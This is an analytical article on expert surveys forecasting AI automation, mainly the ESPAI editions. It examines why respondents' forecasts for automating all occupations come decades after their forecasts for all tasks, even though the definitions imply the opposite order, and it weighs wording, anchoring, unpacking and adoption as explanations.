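# Question wording and framing effects in surveys on automating AI research

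## What exactly have surveys asked researchers about automating AI research?

Surveys of people who publish AI research are a common source of forecasts about when machines will be able to do human work, including AI research. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). In its 2023 edition, the combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and a 50% chance by 2116 that they could do every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), who published the figures in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, call the gap surprising and say they do not know what causes it.

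These surveys single out the occupation of AI researcher because of an old argument about feedback. If AI systems did the research, they would speed up the development of better AI systems, which would do the research faster still. People would like experts to say when that might begin, but the experts have answered a handful of differently worded questions, so it helps to look at the wording before the dates they gave.

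### The surveys and the people who answered them

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the first ESPAI with outside co-authors in 2016 and repeated it in 2022 and 2023, keeping nearly all the questions the same. The three editions drew 352, 738 and 2,778 respondents. Much of the 2023 increase came from a longer invitation list. In 2016 and 2022 the organizers invited authors at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 they added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. The added venues seem to have made little difference to the results, since Grace and colleagues found that NeurIPS and ICML authors, who made up 58% of the 2023 respondents, had opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

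*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts' own record of that edition, reports that the organizers collected the names of people who had published at the six venues in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. They first tried the survey on two random batches of 1,003 people, offering payment to only one batch, and after comparing the response rates decided to offer everyone $50. About 8% of the emails bounced. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 15% answered at least one question, compared with 17% in 2022.

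A 15% response rate is not unusual for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate was nearer 10% for surveys that invited more than 20,000 people. Katja Grace, who has led every edition of ESPAI, defends the survey's methods in *FAQ* (Grace, 2025). She points to a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues that had 53% more respondents than ESPAI's 2023 edition but a response rate of only 4%.

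The larger worry is that the people who answered may think differently from those who did not. Most of Grace's defense on this point concerns the survey's figures on human extinction, which have attracted the most criticism. For instance, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Her most useful check on the dates looks at where people studied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and as a group they expected machines to overtake people sooner, so the published dates may be slightly late. Only 7.6% of respondents reported having thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. They are experts in building AI, but they were giving quick estimates in a survey designed to take about 15 minutes.

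To fit more questions in, AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent only part of the survey, so most questions reached between 5% and 50% of respondents. No one was asked both the question about all tasks and the question about all occupations. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the first and 774 answered the second, so the 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is between the forecasts of two different groups. Because the groups were assigned at random, they should have held much the same views on average, and whatever led some researchers to ignore the invitation would have affected both groups alike. Participation bias could therefore shift both dates, but it is a poor explanation for the gap between them.

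Grace wrote in October 2025 that she had run a fourth edition of the survey in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon". The 2023 figures were still in use in early 2026, when *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, called that edition the most recent large expert survey. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in another survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That finding is about what researchers want, so it doesn't update the forecasts of 2047 and 2116, which both rest on answers from October 2023. Because those answers are three years old, the two dates are better evidence of how wording changes a forecast than of what researchers now expect.

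### The definitions

The milestone about tasks is called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents read that it is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The milestone about occupations is called full automation of labor (FAOL). It is reached when all occupations are "fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one better and more cheaply than human workers.

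The questionnaire doesn't explain "unaided", but on a plain reading it rules out human help, so a programmer who doubles her output with an AI assistant has not brought her occupation any closer to meeting the definition. The machine must also do the work both "better and more cheaply". A system that produced better research than any human team, but cost ten times the team's salaries, would fail. Respondents have to decide for themselves whether "human workers" means typical workers or the best ones, which could matter a lot for AI research.

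Respondents also read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". They should forecast when machines could do the work, whatever employers, regulators or customers then decide. If hospitals kept using human surgeons for twenty years after a robot could operate better for less money, the forecast should exclude those twenty years. Respondents must also set aside anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Without this exclusion, a single job reserved for humans by its nature could delay FAOL forever.

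The instruction about feasibility is easy to overlook. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, a reading the questionnaire rules out. This misreading would make the later date look natural, since deployment takes time. A hurried respondent could make the same mistake, although the survey did not measure how many did.

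The two definitions are similar. Respondents estimate when HLMI will exist, but for FAOL they estimate when, for any occupation, machines "could be built to carry out the task". Taken literally, that condition is easier to meet, so FAOL should come sooner than HLMI, yet respondents put it later. The FAOL wording also calls an occupation a "task", and if an occupation is a task, then machines that can do every task can already do every occupation.

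### What a respondent sees

In AI Impacts' questionnaire, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the first of seven parts asked about HLMI or about occupations. It came straight after the welcome page, so no earlier question could influence the answers.

Respondents on the HLMI path read the definition, followed by an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This excludes scenarios such as a war or a collapse in research funding. They then give their forecast as three numbers. In optional boxes, they can comment on how they understood the question and which considerations mattered.

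The occupations path is longer. It opens with the definition of a fully automatable occupation and leaves out the sentence about science continuing undisrupted. Below the definition is a grid with four rows:

- truck driver
- surgeon
- retail salesperson
- AI researcher

Respondents enter three numbers in each row. They then name an existing occupation that they think will be among the last to become fully automatable, read a reminder to consider feasibility and not adoption, and enter three numbers for that occupation too. The definition of FAOL appears only after this, with three boxes of its own. By then, these respondents have given fifteen numbers about particular jobs and have tried to think of the job that is hardest to automate. The HLMI respondents have done neither. Grace and colleagues describe the same sequence for the 2023 survey.

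AI Impacts evidently meant the two sets of questions to measure much the same thing, since its survey software labels the occupations block "HLMI via jobs".

The AI-researcher question is one row in a grid. The row gives only the job title, without specifying what an AI researcher does or whether the job includes choosing research problems, supervising students or raising money. A respondent who thinks of a doctoral student running experiments is therefore predicting the date of a different event from one who thinks of the head of a laboratory. In 2023, respondents skipped this question most often, though 90% of those who saw it answered, and respondents on the HLMI path did not see it.

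The survey also covers AI research in two other forms. One is a set of narrow tasks, a few of which are pieces of AI research, such as fine-tuning a language model or replicating a machine learning paper. In 2023 there were 39 tasks, and each respondent estimated when four of them would become feasible. The tasks have a separate standard: one is "feasible" if one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to, regardless of the cost relative to a human worker.

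The other form asks some respondents how likely the feedback argument is to be broadly correct. The argument is that if "AI systems do nearly all research and development", progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 people who answered in 2023, 29% called it likely or quite likely, 24% put it at about even and 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. The question is about the effects of automated research, so the answers don't forecast when it will arrive.

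### Two ways of giving a date

Every question about timing also comes in two answer formats. AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent to one format and keeps it the same throughout the survey to avoid confusion. In both formats, the respondent gives three answers, each pairing a probability with a length of time.

In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents are given a set of probabilities and estimate how many years it will take for an event to become that likely. For example, a researcher asked how many years will pass before there is a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI might answer 5, 20 and 60.

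In the fixed-years format, the survey gives the periods and the respondent fills in the chances. The same researcher, asked how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years, might answer 25%, 50% and 80%. These answers are consistent with the earlier ones, since both sets could lie on a single rising curve that passes through 50% at 20 years. Someone with settled beliefs and a good grasp of probability would give answers on the same curve in either format.

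The longest fixed period differs between the two paths. It is 40 years for HLMI in both the 2022 and 2023 questionnaires, and 50 years for the occupations and FAOL in the 2022 questionnaire. Both periods are short compared with the headline dates. Fifty years from 2023 is 2073, so nobody who answered about FAOL in this format gave a probability for any year near 2116.

AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs, then averages the curves of everyone on the same path, with both formats pooled. This average is the aggregate forecast, and the single date reported for each path is the year its forecast crosses 50%, which is 2047 for one and 2116 for the other.

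The surveys use two answer formats to detect framing effects. A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by how a question is asked, when the thing asked about is the same or nearly so. The two formats test this cleanly because the milestone, definition and instructions are identical and only the blanks to fill in differ. A framing effect appeared in all three editions, with answers from people given fixed years putting the milestone later.

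The difference between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is harder to classify. Grace and colleagues call it a framing effect insofar as the two terms refer to the same event, but they allow that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions suggest. They also point out other differences between the two sets of questions. Only HLMI respondents were told to assume that science would continue undisturbed, and only FAOL respondents were first asked about a series of particular jobs.

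## How far apart are the forecasts for all tasks, all occupations and AI researchers?

In all three editions with published results, one group of respondents predicted that all occupations would be automated (FAOL) decades later than another group predicted for all tasks (HLMI). In 2023, the gap was 69 years.

| Edition | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap at 50% |
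|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2036 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These are the aggregate forecasts from Grace and colleagues, who give the 2016 survey's forecast for FAOL as 2138 in a table and 2136 in their text, seemingly because of rounding. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018), the original paper on that survey, put FAOL 122 years away and rounded this to 120 in the abstract.

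The gap in years between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts was smallest in 2023, but the ratio between them was larger than in 2016 because the HLMI forecast had shortened proportionally more. FAOL was forecast to be 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016 (122 years against 45) and 3.9 times as far away in 2023 (93 years against 24).

The two forecasts have also moved differently over time. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 26 years later. Over the next fourteen months, HLMI moved 13 years earlier and FAOL 48. If both questions measured a single expectation about human-level machines, the answers should rise and fall together. Some of the swing in FAOL is probably chance, since only 97 people answered that question in 2016 and 202 in 2022. Grace and colleagues tested the 2022 to 2023 change among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format.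 After trimming extreme answers, they found that the average FAOL forecast had dropped by 38 years, with a confidence interval of 13 to 62. The drop was probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

In both the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for AI researcher falls after the date for all tasks (HLMI) and before the date for all occupations (FAOL). The blogger Peter (2017), in *Do AI Experts Exist?*, read the 2016 date from a chart in the survey's paper as about 88 years away, or roughly 2104. By 2023 the date for AI researcher had moved earlier, while the dates for the other three named occupations (truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson) had moved later.

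### The order that the definitions require

The definitions leave room for a gap between HLMI and FAOL, but only in the opposite direction.

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, then HLMI implies FAOL. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, decides whether to operate, cuts, stitches and explains the result to the family. Fitting these pieces together is also a task, since a human surgeon does it. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can therefore do the surgeon's whole job, and the same reasoning covers every other occupation.

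FAOL in turn implies that machines can do the job of AI researcher, because AI researcher is an occupation. The implication holds regardless of what occupations consist of.

An event cannot be more likely than something it implies. In every scenario where HLMI has arrived by 2050, FAOL has arrived as well, and there may be further scenarios with FAOL but without HLMI. So for any date *t*, a coherent forecaster's probabilities must satisfy:

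P(AI researcher automatable by *t*) ≥ P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*)

For dates, the order is reversed. The year in which AI researcher reaches a 50% chance can be no later than the year for FAOL, which can be no later than the year for HLMI. The published forecasts are 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, which would be coherent if the two dates were swapped.

The order does not have to hold for someone who thinks a job is more than its tasks, or who allows for disruptions to science in one forecast but not the other.

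### Testing the order on the 2016 answers

Aggregate dates are a poor test of this order because they depend partly on the curves that analysts fit to the answers. The medians of respondents' raw answers are a better test. Katja Grace published them in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The left half of the table comes from the fixed-probabilities format and the right half from the fixed-years format.

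| 2016 medians | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 20 years | Chance in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | 25 | 50 | 100 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Occupation the respondent named as among the last | 50 | 100 | 200 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% |
| FAOL | 50 | 90 | 200 | 0% | 0.01% | 3% |
| HLMI | 15 | 40 | 100 | 1% | 10% | 30% (in 40 years) |

The median chance of automation within 20 years was 1% for AI researcher and 0.01% for all occupations (FAOL). Respondents were right to give one occupation a better chance than all occupations together. The median for all tasks (HLMI) should then have been 0.01% or less, but it was 10%.

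AI Impacts described this as a difference of "a factor of a thousand", but that ratio is very sensitive to small changes in the FAOL median. It would have been a factor of ten if the median answer for FAOL had been 1%, and undefined if it had been zero. A difference of ten percentage points is a fairer description. The comparison also rests on few people, since the 97 FAOL respondents were split between the two formats.

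The forecasts for a 50% chance lead to the same conclusion. They were 50 years for AI researcher, 90 for FAOL and 40 for HLMI. AI researcher comes before FAOL, as it should, but FAOL comes 50 years after HLMI when it should come no later than HLMI.

The other columns agree. AI researcher is level with FAOL or ahead of it in all six, and FAOL is behind HLMI in all six. In the last column, HLMI respondents gave a 30% chance within 40 years, while FAOL respondents gave only 3% within 50. (The survey's authors meant to ask about 50 years in both cases. The 40 was a mistake in 2016, and they kept it in later editions so that the results would stay comparable.)

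The comparison between AI researcher and HLMI matters most for forecasts of automated AI research, and these answers are also out of order. HLMI covers every task in AI research and all other tasks, so it should be the harder milestone. Yet the median chance within 20 years was ten times higher for HLMI, and the median time to a 50% chance was ten years shorter. The medians match only for a 90% chance, at 100 years.

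The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts was large among respondents educated in Asia and in North America, so it was not due to one unusual group. Grace and colleagues grouped the 2016 respondents by where they took their first degree. Those who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and FAOL in 104, while those who had studied in North America expected HLMI in 74 years and FAOL in 169.

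### The same comparison in 2023

Tom Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 data for AI Impacts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the raw answers for HLMI and FAOL, with these medians:

| 2023 medians | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 20 years | Longest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5 | 20 | 50 | 10% | 30% | 50% (in 40 years) |
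| FAOL | 40 | 70 | 100 | 0% | 2% | 10% (in 50 years) |

Full automation of labor (FAOL) again fails the test in every column. Respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 2% chance. The typical respondent asked about FAOL expected it to take 40 years to reach a 10% chance, while the typical respondent asked about HLMI expected a 50% chance within 20 years.

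Between 2016 and 2023, researchers' median estimate of the time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 40 years to 20, and the estimate for FAOL fell from 90 to 70. Seven years of progress in AI, including the release of ChatGPT, made researchers expect both milestones sooner but left the gap between them at 50 years. The aggregate dates are 69 years apart, so most of the 69-year gap is already present in the raw answers, and the rest comes from the way analysts combine them.

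The HLMI and FAOL forecasts overlap, despite their different medians. For the wait until a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ran from 7 to 50 years. For FAOL, they ran from 20 to 200 years. About 15% of FAOL respondents gave 20 years or less, as early as the typical HLMI forecast. But about 85% of HLMI respondents gave 50 years or less, while the typical FAOL answer was 70 years.

The means are useless here because "never" was recorded as 100 million years. The mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL was 784,000 years, and three or four such answers among several hundred would produce a mean of that size. These few answers have almost no effect on the median, so people who think full automation is impossible cannot account for the gap.

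### Whose inconsistency is it?

No respondent answered both questions, so the survey doesn't show that any particular AI researcher holds contradictory beliefs.

A hypothetical respondent, Ana, gets the HLMI question and answers 20 years, but might have said 15 if asked about all occupations. Another, Ben, gets the occupations path and answers 70 years for FAOL, but might have said 90 if asked about all tasks. Both respect the logical order but disagree about how fast AI will progress, and the survey records only Ana's 20 and Ben's 70.

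This explanation works for two people but not for a large survey. Respondents were randomly assigned one of the questions, so each group should have had about as many people like Ana as like Ben. If every respondent's answers to the two questions would have followed the logical order, the median FAOL forecast could not have been 50 years later than the median HLMI forecast, except through a very unlikely random assignment.

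In 2023, about 85% of those asked about HLMI put a 50% chance of it within 50 years, and at least half of those asked about FAOL put a 50% chance of it 70 or more years away. If both groups represent the same population, these shares must overlap by at least 35%. So at least a third of respondents, give or take sampling error, would have answered 50 years or less if asked about HLMI and 70 years or more if asked about FAOL.

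Many respondents had probably never worked out a date for either milestone, so they formed an opinion when they read the question and would have formed a different one if asked a different question. That is not the same as believing a contradiction. Adamczewski mentions that a purist would call expert opinion undefined or unstable instead of saying that the experts disagree.

In the occupations path, by contrast, the same people gave dates for AI researcher and for FAOL, one after the other. The median date for AI researcher was earlier, which is consistent with FAOL including every occupation. Respondents mostly answered consistently when they could see both questions.

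Respondents asked about both occupations and FAOL gave slightly inconsistent forecasts. In 2016 the median wait for a 50% chance was 100 years for the occupation that people had just named as among the last to be automated, but 90 years for FAOL, which includes that occupation. Respondents who had studied in Asia put AI researcher 109 years away and FAOL 104. If the same people answered both questions in each pair, some of them must have put FAOL before an occupation it includes, which is impossible. The same pattern could also arise if a few people skipped one of the questions. These gaps are five or ten years, and an inconsistency of half a century appears only in the comparison between separate groups.

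### How the authors and early readers took it

Grace and colleagues said little about the gap in 2018. They described FAOL as a "logically similar question that emphasized consequences for employment", reported that its forecasts were much later, and put both figures in the abstract without comment.

Grace was blunter than the 2025 paper on the AI Impacts page about the same survey. She wrote that FAOL is "logically required" to come before HLMI, called the difference a large framing effect, and said that asking about specific jobs "massively changes HLMI forecasts". Adamczewski agrees with her earlier reading. He treats the two questions as framings of one question and argues that they should in principle get the same answer.

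Peter was among the first outsiders to notice the problem, within days of the paper appearing in 2017. He subtracted 45 years from 120 and asked what could happen during the 75 years when machines do every task better and more cheaply than people but cannot take over every job. He considered jobs that are mostly about status, such as being queen, but doubted that machine learning researchers had those in mind. He suspected instead that researchers were telling people what they wanted to hear, promising funders quick results and voters safe jobs. He had no direct evidence for this. The two forecasts also came from different groups, so no respondent predicted the 75-year gap.

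He had been 90% confident that human-level AI was between 10 and 300 years away, but the episode led him to widen the range to between 8 and 400. Grace and colleagues similarly write in their 2025 paper that if seemingly unimportant wording changes can move the answers this far, even the combined answer to any one question may be a poor guide to the truth.

A third estimate from the survey is weak evidence that the HLMI date is better than the FAOL date. Grace and colleagues asked people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. In 2023, extending each person's rate of progress in a straight line gave a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But each answer concerns one research area, such as speech recognition, and the areas together don't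 cover every task that people do. Even if all of these projections came true, there could be plenty of work left that machines could not do.

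## Why would people expect all tasks to be automated long before all jobs?

Nobody has established why forecasts for all occupations (FAOL) come decades later than forecasts for all tasks (HLMI), when the definitions imply that FAOL should come no later than HLMI. There are five main possible explanations, and more than one could be true. Respondents may understand a "task" as something smaller than the definition allows. Only the FAOL group saw questions about particular jobs, which may have led them to start from a late date or to think of more obstacles. Only the HLMI group was told to assume that science would continue undisrupted, which may have made their forecasts earlier. And the FAOL group may have been forecasting when employers will use the machines, rather than when machines could do the work.

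### A narrower idea of a task

In everyday speech, a task is something one person can hand to another with instructions. A job also involves noticing what needs doing, coordinating with colleagues and taking the blame when something goes wrong. A respondent who draws this distinction might expect machines to analyze language data better than any linguist, and write clearer prose, long before they could replace a linguist. The definition of HLMI, read strictly, covers coordination too, but the questionnaire doesn't define "task".

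If this is the cause, tying tasks firmly to jobs should make the forecasts later. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues came close to testing that in a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They asked 289 authors from NeurIPS and ICML when machines would be "collectively able to perform almost all tasks (>90% of all tasks)" of economic relevance better than the median person paid to do them. They defined the tasks as those in O*NET, a database of what current occupations require. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. They got 2058 when they analyzed the 2016 answers on HLMI by the same method. Defining tasks as parts of jobs still left the forecast far earlier than the 2130s, when the 2016 survey put FAOL.

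The test is confounded by other changes that made the 2019 milestone easier to reach. Machines could fail at up to 10% of tasks, they had to beat only the median worker, and they didn't have to be cheaper. Someone who expected the last 10% of tasks to take an extra fifty years could answer 2060 for this milestone and a far later date for FAOL without contradiction.

Asking about whole professions doesn't always produce a late date. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* reports that the AI professor Toby Walsh asked 849 people when a computer might carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The AI experts' median date for a 50% chance was 2061, or 44 years away, compared with medians of 40 years for HLMI and 90 for FAOL in the 2016 ESPAI. Walsh's question, like the 2019 one, let respondents leave out the hardest work, which may matter more than whether a question mentions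 tasks or jobs.

A variant of this explanation is that "task" suggests mental work, while "occupation" suggests physical work as well. The preprint of the 2023 survey paper raised this possibility, based on the team's experience testing questions. If robotics were the obstacle, respondents should name manual trades as the last jobs to be automated, but they mostly didn't. Grace and colleagues sorted the 2023 answers into occupational categories, and the most common was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and arts, entertainment and media (39).

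### Naming the hardest job first

AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that, just before the question on full automation of labor (FAOL), respondents in the first edition already estimated when the hardest job they could think of would be automated. Anchoring is starting from a number already in mind and adjusting it too little. If respondents anchor, their FAOL answers should stay close to their answers for the hardest job.

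Forecasts for the hardest job and for FAOL stay close. In the 2016 medians that AI Impacts published, the waits for the two were the same at 10% and 90% probability and 10 years apart at 50%. They also moved together between 2022 and 2023. Among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format, Grace and colleagues found that the average wait for a 50% chance, after trimming extreme answers, fell by 32 years for the hardest job and 38 for FAOL, but by only 12 for HLMI. The first two figures are very uncertain (the interval for the hardest job runs from 5 to 59 years), so their similarity may be partly luck.

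Logical consistency alone could produce the same pattern, since someone who has just written "100 years" for novelists should write at least 100 for FAOL. On this view, the earlier questions remind respondents to take "all occupations" literally. The HLMI group gets no such reminder and may read "every task" as something like "most of the difficult things people do".

Some evidence supports that loose reading. The 2016 median for HLMI, 40 years, falls between surgeon (30) and AI researcher (50), so it looks more like a date for a demanding job than for the most demanding one. In 2023 the aggregate forecast for HLMI came before the one for surgeon, although surgery is made up of tasks. It also came before the forecast for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but this is arguably weaker evidence because few human workers can solve those problems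 either. In the 2019 survey, "every task" and "more than 90% of tasks" received almost the same date, which also fits the loose reading.

Naming the hardest job can't explain the whole reversal, though, because respondents give a date for AI researcher before they reach that question. They do so right after giving dates for truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson, for which the median estimates in 2016 were 10, 30 and 13.5 years. Anchoring on those numbers would pull the date for AI researcher earlier, yet it was already 10 years later than the date for HLMI. This part of the reversal may reflect particular reasons researchers have for thinking their own job is hard.

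### Bringing obstacles to mind

Thinking about particular jobs could also delay FAOL without any number acting as an anchor. The relevant idea comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), who argued in *Support Theory* that people judge the probability of a description, and that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, *s*, which is roughly the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is:

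P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

People tend to judge an event more likely when a general description of it is replaced with a list of its parts, which is known as unpacking. For example, when people separately estimate the probabilities of death from heart disease, from cancer and from other natural causes, their estimates add up to more than the probability other people give for death from "natural causes".

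That result concerns events that happen if any one of their parts happens. FAOL requires every occupation to be automatable, and support theory makes no direct prediction about listing the parts of such an event. The theory does apply to FAOL not happening by a given date, since that takes only one occupation, such as surgeon or AI researcher, in which people still can't be replaced. Suppose a respondent starts with support of 30 for FAOL by 2070 and 70 against, which gives a probability of 30%. If going through the jobs raises the support against to 170, the probability drops to 30 / 200, or 15%, even though the respondent has learned nothing new about any job.

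The examples people think of also affect their estimates. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* that listing atypical examples of a category can make it seem less likely than naming the category alone. So the grid alone, with truck drivers at the top, might do little to make the failure of FAOL seem likely. Asking for the hardest job to automate makes respondents think of the best reason to expect a delay.

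Support theory is about probabilities, but half of the respondents gave their forecasts in years. Kruger and Evans (2004) studied time estimates, which are closer to this case, in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*. People gave longer estimates for a chore, such as holiday shopping, when they listed its steps first. They knew the steps and would be doing the chore themselves, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to forecasts about technology a century away.

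Extra detail doesn't always make an event seem less likely. In 2022, AI Impacts asked one group for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and another group for the probability that this would happen because people could not control AI. The second event is a special case of the first, yet its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. AI Impacts suggested that this might be noise, or that respondents were judging how well the story fitted their idea of AI. Noise became less plausible in 2023, when AI Impacts got the same two medians from much larger groups. The detail added in that question was a cause of the event, while the job questions bring obstacles to mind, so unpacking could still lower the forecasts for FAOL, though no edition of the survey has tested this.

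### An assumption about science

The HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted, but the FAOL question did not. FAOL respondents could therefore allow for wars, economic collapse or a ban on AI research, which would make their dates later.

The effect would have to be enormous to account for the gap. In 2023 the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Suppose the two milestones are really the same event and that a disruption would rule it out for the whole period. Then:

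P(FAOL) = P(no disruption) × P(HLMI, given no disruption)

With these medians, the chance of no disruption is 2 / 30, or about 7%. Respondents would have to be 93% sure that something will halt AI progress within 20 years. If some disruptions only slowed progress, respondents would have to be even more sure that a disruption will occur.

Respondents' other answers don't suggest such pessimism. The questions about particular jobs also lacked the instruction, and in 2016 the median chance of automation for truck drivers was 50% within 10 years and 75% within 20. The definition Zhang and colleagues gave their new respondents lacked it too, and the forecast was still 2060, though the easier threshold could have hidden a small effect. The missing instruction may explain a few years of the gap, but it can't explain most of it.

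### Feasibility and adoption

Some respondents may have forecast when machines will replace workers, although the survey asked when machines could replace them, because jobs involve employers, unions, licensing boards and customers, and "full automation of labor" sounds like it describes an economy. The preprint of the 2023 paper also mentioned this possibility, again citing the team's question testing. The instructions should have made this mistake less common in the FAOL group, who read "feasibility, not adoption" twice.

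Respondents seem to have ranked the jobs by how hard they thought the work was for a machine. If adoption were a large influence, the jobs with the strongest legal and social protection should have the latest dates. But in 2016 truck driver had the earliest median date, though driverless trucks need legal approval and must share the road with the public. The median was 30 years for surgeons, who need a license and their patients' trust, and 50 years for AI researchers, who need no license and whose work many employers would gladly automate.

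Adoption could still affect answers to the FAOL question, where respondents consider the whole labor market at once. But for adoption to explain the full gap, the typical respondent would have to expect people to remain employed for about fifty years in work that machines do better and more cheaply. Some researchers may believe that, but it is a strong claim about the economy, and an answer given in less than a minute is weak evidence that they hold it.

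### How closely respondents read the definitions

The explanations based on meaning and on the missing assumption can be right only if respondents notice fairly subtle differences in wording. The evidence that they do is mixed.

The milestone in the 2019 survey was considerably easier than the one in 2016, but the 50% date stayed about 40 years away. This could mean that the definition had little effect, but researchers might also have become more cautious since 2016, which would have canceled out the effect of the easier definition. Zhang and colleagues also gave the old HLMI wording to people who had answered in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. If that shift was real, the easier wording made the 2019 forecast about 16 years earlier, 2060 instead of 2076. However, the shift was not statistically significant, and the two wordings were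 not randomly assigned. People educated in Asia, who tend to give earlier dates, were also scarce among those who replied the second time. AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own because of the rewording.

In a small randomized test in 2023, Grace and colleagues asked people how much society should prioritize AI safety research. Half of them saw a longer definition with an extra example of such research, on reducing bias in AI models. The two halves' answers did not differ significantly. Either respondents skimmed the examples, or they read them and saw that one more changed little.

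Some respondents also plainly misread the questions. About 200 of the 2,752 people who answered timing questions in 2023 gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible. Others typed a calendar year where the survey asked for a number of years. These answers don't cause the gap, because the analysts removed or corrected them, but they show that some respondents were working quickly.

Another result from 2019 suggests that many researchers don't base their date for human-level AI on when they expect machines to learn particular skills. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's dates for human-level machine intelligence and their dates for milestones such as writing a bestselling novel or folding laundry. If the two are usually unconnected, asking people about particular jobs first could easily change their final answer.

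On this evidence, the sequence of job questions is the most likely main cause of the gap, probably together with a loose reading of "every task". The sequence is the largest difference between the two paths, and the FAOL answers are almost the same as the answers for the hardest job. Changes to definitions alone have not clearly moved the dates by more than a decade or two. The evidence is circumstantial because every FAOL respondent has gone through the sequence, so there is no comparison group.

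### A framing effect or two different questions?

Katja Grace and Tom Adamczewski have both treated HLMI (all tasks) and FAOL (all jobs) as two framings of one question. The written definitions support this view, because their small differences would only explain people expecting FAOL before HLMI.

Some readers of the survey have replied that the questions are different. In ordinary English a job is more than a list of tasks, and researchers who answer with that in mind are not confused. But the reply does not explain why people expect FAOL later if it means that HLMI requires a single general system while FAOL could be met by building a separate machine for each job. That may be a fair reading of the two definitions, but it makes FAOL even easier, so FAOL should come sooner.

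The disagreement is partly about whether to judge the answers by the written definitions or by what respondents understood. By the written definitions, the gap is a framing effect. But if respondents understood the two questions differently, they may have answered both sensibly. The HLMI date would then be a forecast of something narrower than machines doing every task. Respondents never described that narrower thing, and it might leave much of the work in many jobs, including AI research, to people.

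A survey could also test the two explanations by telling respondents that "every task" includes doing whole jobs. If they had merely understood "task" more narrowly, their HLMI dates should move close to the FAOL dates and stay there however the survey is arranged. If they have no settled view, their dates should still depend on which questions came before.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

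Each explanation suggests a change that the organizers could make for a randomly chosen half of respondents.

| Change to the survey | What it tests | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about FAOL straight after the welcome page | The influence of the job questions | FAOL moves earlier if they matter |
| Ask people to name the hardest job but not to date it | Anchoring against unpacking | FAOL moves earlier if the number was an anchor, and stays late if thinking of the job was enough |
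| State that "every task" includes doing whole jobs | A narrow idea of a task | HLMI moves later |
| Tell FAOL respondents to assume that science continues | The unequal assumption | FAOL moves earlier |
| Ask for one date when machines could do all jobs and another when employers will use them | Adoption | The first date is much earlier than the usual FAOL date |

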